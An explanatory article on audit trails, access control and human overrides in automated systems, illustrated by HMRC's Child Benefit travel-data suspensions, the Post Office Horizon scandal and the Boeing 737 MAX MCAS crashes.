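# Audit trails and override mechanisms in AI and other automated systems

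## How automated systems record, restrict and override decisions

An audit trail is a record complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct a decision and learn who or what made it. In an override, a person sets aside a machine's decision, recommendation, warning or lock. Automated systems that handle money, medicine, transport or weapons commonly have some version of both. When such a system harms somebody, regulators and the person's family need the records to find out what happened, but somebody else usually holds them.

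Many of these systems contain no artificial intelligence (AI). An accounting program or a locked drug cabinet can keep logs and allow overrides, just like an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The same terms apply to all of them.

### What a log holds

An event log is a list of entries that a system writes automatically as it runs, each recording what happened and when. FedRAMP, the United States federal programme that vets cloud services, reproduces the government's published catalogue of security controls for computer systems. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* requires each entry to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any person or thing associated with it.

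For a decision about a person, an investigator also needs the data that went in, the version of the software that processed them, the result that came out, the action that followed and any step a human took. Take an invented benefits office whose computer searches for households that have moved abroad. Its log might read:

```
02 Mar 02:14:07  travel-match v3.2  INPUT     household 5518: flight out 9 Jan, no flight back
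02 Mar 02:14:08  travel-match v3.2  OUTPUT    probably abroad, score 0.91
02 Mar 02:14:08  payments           ACTION    weekly payment suspended
02 Mar 02:15:30  letters            ACTION    form R-17 sent to address on file
27 Mar 10:41:52  caseworker 207     OVERRIDE  suspension lifted, reason: payslips seen
```

The household went 25 days without its payment, and the log shows which program stopped it and which person restored it. But this record is only an *audit log*, which NIST, the US standards body, defines as a chronological record of system activities. One of NIST's definitions of an *audit trail* also requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". An outsider cannot learn from these five lines who approved version 3.2, who chose to stop the money before asking questions, or whether anybody tested how often a missing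 return flight means that a family has left.

Those facts are usually recorded elsewhere, if at all. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot gives a customer bad advice. To investigate, the bank would have to piece together software versions, settings and approvals from configuration files and email threads. The paper says this is the case in many current deployments. It proposes adding approvals and waivers to the same time-ordered record as the technical events, with the person responsible and the reason for each.

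A real case closely resembles that of the invented office. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and from August 2025 it used Home Office travel data to look for claimants who had left the country. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The data recorded intended journeys, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border appeared never to have returned. HMRC confirmed that claimants were ineligible in 38% of the matches it investigated, and it estimated savings of £60 million. But over 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's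 *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

### Access and override

Access control rules determine which people or programs may read, write or change something in a system. In the invented office, a caseworker may lift a suspension but may not edit the score, and the household can read only its letter. A few technical staff hold privileged access, which bypasses the limits on ordinary users. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(7) Privileged User Accounts* lists database administration and account management among its examples. Someone needs this access to repair databases, but it also makes logs vulnerable, because a person who runs a database may be able to edit the log stored in it. The federal catalogue has a rule requiring two people to approve the deletion of audit records, but none of FedRAMP's security baselines include it.

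The simplest override is a person rejecting a recommendation. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts shown to clinicians treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%), each time picking a reason from a list. The most common reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Many systems record less than this, but it is still limited evidence, because the entry shows only what the clinician planned to do, and checking whether it happened requires another source.

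Dismissing a warning takes little thought, and people do it often. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital program that checks prescriptions at three levels of severity. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription in 96.9% of cases, warnings in 54.2%, and the 52,146 reminders in about 1%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can pass 90%. At that rate, dismissal can become a habit. A dismissed warning can therefore look more negligent in the log than it was, because the same clinician may have dismissed hundreds of false ones that month.

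Emergency access opens a locked record or function at once, provided that the system logs the use and someone reviews it later. Hospitals call it break-glass access. In the version the American Medical Association describes, users must prove their identity again and give a specific reason before the patient's chart opens, and security or compliance staff monitor each use. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes a more general form called "audited override" and leaves each organisation to decide who may use it and when. Reviewing each use is practical only if emergency access is rare. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, which would have left a reviewer roughly 50,000 exceptions to check for misuse.

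A supplier can also change a system remotely by correcting data or installing a new version. The system's users may not notice the change, and any record of it may be in the supplier's files. *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for AI from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, suggests logging who made a modification, under what authority and why. HMRC was in a similar position to a supplier's customer when the Home Office matched claimants against travel records. The 2024 pilot covered 12 months of travel, but the full rollout covered five years. HMRC had not planned this and, the National Audit Office reports, did not discover it until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched had stayed about the same.

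### Why some records stay closed

Classification means labelling a record so that fewer people may read it. Labelling records as state secrets keeps military plans and intelligence sources from an enemy. A trade secret label stops competitors from copying a method that a firm paid to develop. Legal privilege, which is unrelated to privileged access, covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, so that clients can describe their problems frankly and get honest advice. Restricting access to personal data protects the people whom a record describes. For example, the benefits office's log holds a family's travel history, which their neighbours should not be able to read.

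All four purposes are legitimate. But the organisation applying the label is often the one the record would embarrass, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the label fits without reading the record.

### Five ways a trail fails

Suppose that household 5518 never left, and that the family wants to know why its money stopped.

The system may never have recorded the fact that matters. The office logged a flight, but not whether the family boarded it. HMRC had the same gap because Britain does not currently collect border control data on people leaving. HMRC also could not give the auditors an average time for restoring a payment. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call one innocent form of this "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system do not think to record how the organisation around it works, perhaps because they do not realise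 anyone will need to know.

Sometimes a useful record exists but nobody checks it. HMRC's own payroll system showed which claimants were still working in Britain, though it does not cover the self-employed. In the pilot, staff checked it before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process. After complaints arrived, it ran a simplified version on the suspended cases. HMRC told the National Audit Office that about 40% of eligible claimants had had their payments restored automatically by mid-November.

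Somebody may alter or delete the record, and not necessarily for sinister reasons. Every record has a retention period, the time for which an organisation must or may keep it before deletion. If the office deletes its travel matches after 90 days, they will be gone when a family appeals in the fifth month. The federal catalogue requires agencies to keep audit records to support later investigations but leaves the number of days blank. A tamper-evident log guards against secret editing by letting a checker detect later changes or deletions, though detecting a deletion does not restore the lost entry. Such logs often use a hash chain, in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before.

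Even when records of an automated decision are kept, the people affected may not be able to see them. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not get information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and held intellectual property in it. People affected can sue and ask a judge to order the other side to hand over its records (a process called discovery in the US), but that takes a lawyer and a lot of time. Regulators may also lack access. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who wrote that many federal agencies lack authority to make companies retain data, code and documentation, or to subpoena them.

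Finally, the family may get the file but be unable to understand it. An entry such as "Travel-match v3.2, score 0.91" is accurate but useless to them. HMRC's claimants had a milder version of this problem with the letter announcing the enquiry. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received 14 pages with over 70 standard questions, while other travellers received six pages. HMRC's customer service specialists did not help design the letter. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout.

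### A record is not an explanation

A log with none of these failures can still leave the family's main question unanswered. It shows that the program produced 0.91 and that the payment stopped in the same second, but not why a missing flight counted for so much or why the office thought 0.91 was enough. Ojewale and colleagues concede that their own design has this limit, since a trail verifies the order of events but people still have to work out what caused what.

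In the Child Benefit case, a perfect log would have shown that payments stopped without a prior payroll check, but not why. The auditors learned from HMRC that the reason was staffing. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The change was decided at a workshop in May 2025, with no senior official responsible for the scheme as a whole.

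Much research has gone into making a system's output explicable. Cobbe and colleagues think this is too narrow, since problems often start outside the model, in what an organisation uses it for and what its staff assume. They propose reviewability, which means keeping technical and organisational records at every stage, from commissioning a system through building and using it to investigating it, so that a reviewer can assess both a single decision and the process behind it. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine whether an official reached a decision properly and there is no general duty to give reasons. The records have to capture what people actually do, because daily practice drifts away from the manual. They also have to be selective, because recording everything overwhelms the reviewer and creates a store of private information that others may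 want.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat reviewability as part of auditability, which they define as the capacity for independent evaluation whether or not a system is transparent or explainable. The British case supports this view. The matching rule was simple (absence from the country for about 12 weeks or more), so there was hardly anything to explain, and the damage came from a staffing decision and a bad letter. The argument is weaker for a score that a program has learned from data. Good records would show which data went in and which version processed them, but a family could still reasonably ask why those data produced that number. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations help with some concerns.

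Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a benefits office and an aircraft:

- What did the system record? This includes the human steps and the software version as well as the machine's output.
- Who could change or delete the record? Staff with privileged access and outside suppliers count here, and so does a routine deletion date.
- Who could read it, and how soon? HMRC began suspending payments in August 2025. Its internal auditors reported in December, and the public had to wait until June 2026 for the National Audit Office's findings.
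- What trace did an override leave? At best there is a name, a time and a reason, in a log that the person who made the override cannot edit.

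## The Post Office Horizon system and undisclosed remote access

Horizon is accounting software that the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post office counters, began introducing to its branches in late 1999. It records sales and keeps running totals of cash and stock, and it contains no AI. The Post Office used those totals to demand money from the people who ran its branches, and to prosecute hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Fujitsu, the technology company that ran Horizon, could remotely insert entries into a branch's accounts and make them look like the branch's own.

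This came out in *Bates v Post Office*, a lawsuit by 555 current and former branch operators. The fullest account is the judge's, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), handed down on 16 December 2019.

### How a branch came to owe money

Most branches belong to subpostmasters, who run them under contract, often inside a shop. Every four or five weeks the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the figures. Horizon compared them with the totals it had calculated from the opening balance and the transactions since. If the till held £100 less than Horizon's total, the subpostmaster had to put in £100 of their own. For shortfalls above £150 they could "settle centrally", which meant asking the Post Office for time to pay.

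The branch could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster signed off the accounts, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. Torstein Godeseth, Horizon's chief architect at Fujitsu, testified that this omission was deliberate (paragraph 1018). Subpostmasters had to phone a helpline instead, and the accounting system did not record their dispute. The finished statement therefore looked the same whether they had agreed with the figure or disputed it. Subpostmasters who signed off figures they knew to be wrong so they could open the next morning risked a charge of false accounting.

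Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) draws on the Post Office's computer expert, Robert Worden, to explain double-entry bookkeeping, an old defence against accounting mistakes. Every transaction changes two lists. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by one book. A mistake in only one list unbalances the totals, so a bookkeeper can find it quickly.

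This check is much less useful when software repeats a whole transaction. At Dalmellington in Scotland, a subpostmaster moved £8,000 to a second branch that she also ran. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Godeseth testified that the bug made it look as though the user had done the same thing several times. Fujitsu found 112 such incidents at 88 branches between 2010 and 2015. The Post Office maintained that it had corrected any financial effect by sending branches "transaction corrections". It issued over 100,000 of these a year for all causes. But even Worden accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts (paragraph 970).

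### Changing a branch's accounts from outside

Fujitsu needed remote access to repair faults in thousands of branches. A support centre of about 30 people in Bracknell, west of London, did this work.

In the original Horizon, which ran until 2010, each branch stored its transactions on its own counters. A program called Riposte copied them to central servers and copied data back to the branches. Staff with enough access could write an entry on a central server, and Riposte would deliver it to the branch. Riposte attached the time, a counter number and a user's identity to each entry. An entry inserted at the counter appeared under the subpostmaster's name if the subpostmaster was logged in at the time, and with a blank name if nobody was logged in (paragraph 318).

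Fujitsu staff could give these entries the number of a real counter. The entries would then look, to the subpostmaster and anyone else reading the same records, like something done in the branch. Fraser called this "extremely important evidence" (paragraph 321). The Post Office had originally argued that nobody could mistake the entries for a branch's own, because they would carry a counter number above 32, which no branch used.

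Godeseth said staff normally tried to label their insertions. They might use counter 11 when correcting counter 1, or attach a comment with the support ticket number. But subpostmasters could not see the comments. The standard extracts of the audit archive also did not show who had inserted an entry, so an investigator had to examine the raw data to find out (paragraph 310).

In December 2007, with the Post Office's approval, Fujitsu inserted an opposite entry to cancel a sale of 1,000 US dollars, worth £484, that Horizon had recorded without the matching payment. The support ticket included the comment "it's best that the branch is not advised". Two days later the branch had a loss of $1,000, which Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu engineer, recorded as apparently genuine. Godeseth accepted in court that the correction seemed to have caused it. The Post Office's lawyers argued that one of the changes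 had affected only a back-office system. Fraser rejected this, partly because no witness had said so. Fujitsu never produced the message it had inserted, which would have been the best evidence.

Horizon Online replaced the original system in 2010 and moved branch records to a central database. Fujitsu then had other ways in, and the Post Office had one of its own:

| Route | What it allowed | Trace it left | Paragraphs of the judgment |
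|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent through central servers (until 2010) | Adding entries to a branch's accounts | Could show the subpostmaster's identity and a real counter number | 310–321 |
| Balancing Transaction tool (from 2010) | Inserting a missing half of a transaction | Wrote to audit logs | 337–345, 388 |
| APPSUP, a privileged role | Almost any change to the database | Until July 2015, only the times of logging on and off | 388–398, 1008 |
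| Global User, a Post Office role | Inserting transactions while physically in the branch | Somebody at the branch would probably know of the visit | 1005 |

The Post Office's solicitors said that Fujitsu had used the balancing tool 2,297 times, and that only one use had affected branch accounts. That use was in March 2010, when staff corrected a £4,000 error with the subpostmaster's consent. Fraser thought the argument over this tool was relatively unimportant, because people with the APPSUP role could do far more.

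### What the privileged-user logs left out

Fujitsu's rules reserved APPSUP for emergencies and required temporary permission and a log of each session, but everyone in the support centre had it for years. When a Fujitsu architect objected in 2011, Chambers replied, "When we go off piste we use appsup." Godeseth took this to mean fixing problems for which staff had no script.

There were no privileged-user logs at all before 2009. From then until July 2015 they recorded only when somebody logged on and off. An invented example shows how little that is:

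```
14 May 09:12:20  support-user-17  LOG ON
14 May 11:40:03  support-user-17  LOG OFF
```

The log does not show whether Support-user-17 spent those two and a half hours reading error messages or rewriting a branch's cash balance. Both sides' experts agreed that even after July 2015 the logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access. A tamper-evident log would not have solved this, because it can only protect entries that have been recorded.

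The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019, which Worden equated to about one each working day. Stephen Parker, who ran Fujitsu's support for the Post Office, disputed the count and expected that nearly all the uses were support work that did not change transactions. He may have been right, but he had not examined the logs, and for most of the period they could not have shown whether he was. The judgment establishes that Fujitsu staff could change accounts unseen and sometimes did, but it does not establish how often they did so, or that a remote change caused any particular claimant's loss.

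Other controls were also inconsistent. Fujitsu kept forms for approving changes to live data, but staff filled in a fair number of them after the changes were made, and the person who requested a change was often the one who monitored it (paragraph 1009). In 2011 the Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, warned it about weak controls at its IT suppliers, writing that they had "again identified weaknesses".

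### How the denial collapsed

Richard Roll worked in the support centre from 2001 to 2004. In a July 2016 witness statement, he said that Fujitsu had extensive remote access to branch systems and could change transactions without the subpostmaster knowing.

Parker answered in November 2018 that this account of Fujitsu's powers was "inaccurate and misleading". He corrected himself in further statements in January and February 2019, just before the trial. Under cross-examination he said he had only meant that such changes were infrequent. But he also admitted he had known Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch counters when he signed the first statement. Fraser found him a very unsatisfactory witness.

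Fujitsu's attempt to count past insertions had a similar problem. Parker's team searched old support tickets for several commands but left out "RiposteImport", one of the commands staff had used to insert transactions. A colleague ran a wider search during the trial and found more cases. The Post Office's solicitors disclosed them the night before Parker was due to give evidence.

Godeseth had repeated the claim about counter numbers above 32 in his statement. He got it from Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had been an expert witness in some of the Post Office's prosecutions, and did not learn until 2019 that it was wrong. The Post Office did not call Jenkins at this trial. Shortly before Godeseth finished his evidence, the Post Office applied unsuccessfully to have Fraser removed from the case.

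It is less clear what the Post Office itself knew. Notes of a 2010 meeting attended by at least one Post Office employee discuss a bug then affecting about 40 branches. One option was for Fujitsu to write a new value into each branch's accounts. According to the notes, this could lead to "questions of 'tampering'" and had moral implications if the branches were not told. Those present preferred another option. So somebody at the Post Office had reason to know about remote changes nine years before the trial, though Fraser made no findings on who knew what and when. He did conclude that Fujitsu's secrecy had led the Post Office to make misleading public statements (paragraph 934).

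### An archive that few people could open

Horizon also had an audit archive, which recorded what happened in each branch, down to the keystrokes. Software could write each entry only once. Subpostmasters had no access to the archive, but they could see their own transaction logs for 42 days, later 60, and print them on till rolls. A single day's printout for a busy branch could be many metres long.

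The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for archive data. Its contract covered a set number of requests a year, and each further request cost hundreds of pounds, though the two sides in court disagreed about the exact price. Some internal documents suggest that the charge discouraged requests. Staff usually relied instead on management systems such as Credence, which did not record every keystroke.

The Post Office argued that it could not consult the archive for every transaction correction, and both Coyne and Fraser agreed. But Fraser saw no good reason not to consult it when a subpostmaster disputed a loss, especially in a criminal case.

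An incident at Lepton, in Yorkshire, shows why. In October 2012 Credence indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a £76.09 phone bill payment, and the Post Office charged the branch for it. The subpostmaster paid but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant. Jenkins then checked the archive and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, so similar errors could easily have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

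Defendants in criminal cases received incomplete information. Seema Misra, who ran the West Byfleet branch in Surrey, was convicted at Guildford Crown Court in 2010 after Jenkins gave evidence for the prosecution. The detailed transaction logs obtained for her branch covered December 2006 to December 2007. In a March 2010 email, Jenkins concluded that a bug found at Callendar Square, in Falkirk, could not have affected her, because Fujitsu had fixed it in March 2006 and her branch showed no sign of it. That reasoning may well be sound for this one bug. But the email did not mention that a colleague had written in 2006 that the problem had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks.

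Misra could hardly have asked for support tickets she did not know existed. Even in the *Bates* case, the Post Office at one stage called these documents irrelevant. As late as January 2019, its solicitors wrote that the Callendar Square bug was known to have affected only one branch. A Fujitsu spreadsheet disclosed the next month listed 30 branches. In September 2019, after the trial had ended, Fujitsu handed over about 5,000 more entries from its database of known errors.

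The archive also had limits. Fraser describes it as complete and accurate (paragraph 906), but he lists gaps and duplicates in it among the failures of Horizon's controls (paragraph 988). He also accepts Worden's description of it as holding only events that began at a branch counter, which is hard to reconcile with his own findings on inserted messages. Even an accurate record could mislead. Another bug made old entries reappear a year later, so subpostmasters had to pay the wrong amount. Jenkins noted that the audit trail had worked correctly, because it accurately recorded those payments.

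### The presumption that the computer was right

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the machine had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. Parliament did so in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, as the Post Office was rolling out Horizon nationwide.

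There is a reasonable case for the presumption. Almost every trial now involves some computer record, and proving that every phone bill and bank statement came from a working machine would be slow and expensive. The old rule also let defendants challenge reliable evidence on technicalities. Under the presumption, the prosecution still has to prove that the computer was reliable once a defendant raises a real doubt.

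But a defendant needs evidence to raise that doubt. Subpostmasters could say that the figures were wrong, but the error logs, support tickets and archive were all held by Fujitsu or the Post Office. Even Fujitsu had not known about all the bugs that the experts in *Bates* identified.

A system can also be right almost all the time and still be a poor guide to a disputed case. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day. If only one in ten million went wrong (an invented figure), there would still be about four errors in a six-day week, and the affected branches would be among those complaining. During the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a Horizon bug. Fraser disagreed. The overall error rate matters less once there is an unexplained shortfall, because the question is then whether a bug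 is more or less likely than theft or a mistake at the counter.

Bringing back the old rule might not have protected the subpostmasters. Fujitsu's witnesses signed inaccurate statements even in a High Court case where the other side had expert help, so somebody would probably have signed a certificate saying that Horizon worked. Access to the error records would have been more useful, because subpostmasters could have used them to test the certificate. European Union law goes further in product liability claims, where a court can presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence.

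The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence from January to April 2025 on the English presumption that computers work correctly. The ministry suggested excluding routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings from any change, which would address much of the practical objection to reform.

### The human cost and the unfinished inquiry

The Post Office settled the *Bates* case for £57.75 million in December 2019, days before the judgment. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

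Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry. The first volume of his report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. Williams considered it a real possibility that at least 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them or their families, though he could not be certain of the cause in every case. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. Others went bankrupt, lost their homes or fell ill. Williams also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon was capable of error.

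He left his findings on who was responsible for the final part of the report. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* carried no headline about that part's publication in the month to 1 December 2026, but it may have been published earlier. The government tracks its response to the recommendations made so far on a public dashboard, last updated on 13 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). Police said at the end of November that their criminal investigation was focused on 15 suspects.

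In 2015, the Post Office was still telling subpostmasters that there was no evidence of computer faults causing losses at the branches in question. It has since apologised, as has Fujitsu, whose European head told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. A Computer Weekly headline listed on NewsNow suggests that the amount was still unsettled in November 2026. The experts in *Bates* agreed that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was far more robust than earlier ones.

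## The Boeing 737 MAX and the flight data recorder

The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have cleared the subpostmasters. Airliners, by contrast, must carry crash-resistant recorders, which a government investigator opens after an accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Their recorders showed that automatic software, which contained no AI, had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

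### What the recorders store and who opens them

A flight data recorder is an event log for an aircraft. It stores measurements such as speed, altitude, engine power and the positions of the controls. The recorder on Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two 737 MAX flights to crash, tracked 1,790 measurements and held about 69 hours of data from 19 flights, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

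A cockpit voice recorder stores sound, including conversations, radio calls, engine noise, warnings and clicks. Investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed or when something failed, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads, and other countries involved, such as the one where it was built, can send accredited representatives. Australia's ATSB appointed one to help Indonesia's KNKT download data from the Lion Air recorders. Investigators from Singapore and the United States also attended when KNKT read the data recorder, as did Boeing, which could therefore see the evidence early but did not control it.

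These investigations are meant to prevent accidents, and KNKT warns that its reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose". Annex 13 also tells countries not to release cockpit recordings for other uses unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Pilots might speak less freely if they expected their last words to be broadcast. The Lion Air recording was therefore not released, though the families could read excerpts in KNKT's report.

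Searchers recovered the data recorder three days after the crash. Within a month, DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reported the main finding, that an automatic system had kept pushing the nose down. Searchers did not find the voice recorder until January 2019. KNKT briefed the families on its conclusions in October 2019, two days before publishing them.

### MCAS and the switches that override it

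The MAX's engines are bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affects how it handles. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft "feels and flies like other 737s", in Boeing's words as quoted by The Independent.

MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. When MCAS calculated that a stall was near, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor for the angle, so one bad reading could activate it.

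Pilots could reverse this with electric trim, which moved the stabiliser the other way while they held a switch, but MCAS could start again seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use the cut-out switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. This override also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### Lion Air 610

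On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. On the next two flights, the left and right sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees. The maintenance manual required a test after installation, and a later trial by Boeing and American investigators confirmed that the test could detect a badly calibrated sensor. The engineer did not record the test readings and instead gave KNKT photographs, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and others were of a different aircraft.

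The crew who flew to Jakarta that evening met the same automatic nose-down commands and landed safely. At about 10,000 feet, the data recorder logged a command that did not move the stabiliser, and KNKT inferred that the crew had used the cut-out switches. They later restored the power, met more automatic commands and cut it again. But in the aircraft's written log they listed only disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. Engineers in Jakarta worked on those problems and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m. The data recorder already held evidence of the bad sensor and the override, but it was installed to help explain accidents rather than to brief the next crew.

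That crew took off at 6.20 a.m. and flew for about 11 minutes. After they fully retracted the flaps for the second time, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. For about five minutes, the captain usually trimmed the nose up for at least as long as MCAS trimmed it down. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He told the captain he could not find it, then found it and read it aloud.

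The captain then asked him to take over. In the published excerpts, the captain does not tell him how much nose-up trim he had been using. Times in the table are in UTC. A lower trim figure means the stabiliser was pushing the nose further down.

| Time | Software trims nose down | First officer trims nose up | Trim afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | | 1 second | 3.5 |
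| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | | 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | | 0.3 |
| 23:31:46 | | 2 seconds | not stated |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ended | | not stated |

The software trimmed the nose down for more than twice as long as the first officer trimmed it up. Near the end he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force. The stabiliser was still responding to electric commands, so the crew had apparently not used the cut-out switches. All 189 people on board died.

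### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the switches. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary report, the data recorder showed that the pilots countered the automatic commands with electric trim, followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and cut power to the electric trim. They then found that manual trim was not working. The Independent attributed this to the aircraft's very high speed and reported that the pilots switched the power back on.

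The Ethiopian investigation of the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, found four automatic nose-down commands from MCAS, according to CAPA, an aviation research company. The stabiliser did not move in response to some of them, which fits with the switches being off. The override stopped the software but also cut the electric trim the pilots needed to undo its earlier commands.

Investigators still disagreed on some points despite having good recorder data. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, and American and French investigators said it had ignored or suppressed information from both recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had already objected that the report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance.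 In further comments, published as NTSB (2023), it accused Ethiopia of making substantive changes after the NTSB had reviewed the report, contrary to Annex 13, and of including findings "unsupported by evidence", as Flightradar24 reported. One such finding was that electrical problems had caused the bad sensor readings.

A reader could suspect either side of bias, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the NTSB is an agency of the country that built and certified the MAX. It helps that the NTSB's objections are public, but readers cannot listen to the voice recording and judge for themselves.

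### What Boeing disclosed

The recorders also could not show why the pilots knew so little about MCAS. KNKT told the Lion Air families that the lack of guidance on MCAS in flight manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly, according to The Jakarta Post (2019). KNKT also said MCAS had been approved based on assumptions about how pilots would react to malfunctions. Those assumptions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

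A criminal investigation revealed what Boeing had told the regulator. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, recounts the case. In January 2021, after a two-year investigation, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a prosecution while the company keeps certain promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged.

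The families had not known that the deal was coming. In February 2020 a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families had contacted the Justice Department, which replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised for "a regrettable and inadvertent internal miscommunication". In 2023 a judge ruled that the department had violated the families' right to confer before it reached the deal, but he found that it had made a legal error rather than acted in bad faith, and he let the deal stand. The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit called their petition premature.

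In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge did not approve a new deal under which Boeing would have pleaded guilty. The department then agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made reforms. This time the department first held a video call with the families, whose opinions were mixed. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

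On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenges to both deals. It held that they could no longer contest the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had found the challenge first too early and then too late. The court had a reason for the difference, since there is little to set aside once an agreement has ended. But the families never got a ruling on whether a court could have cancelled the deal while it was in force. In April they asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

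Some families have received money through civil claims. In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded US$29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee, as CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reported.

### When two hours is too short

Most data recorders hold at least a day of flying, but many voice recorders keep only the last two hours. They record for as long as the aircraft has power, replacing the oldest sound with the newest. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording, but after a safe landing somebody has to switch the recorder off to preserve it.

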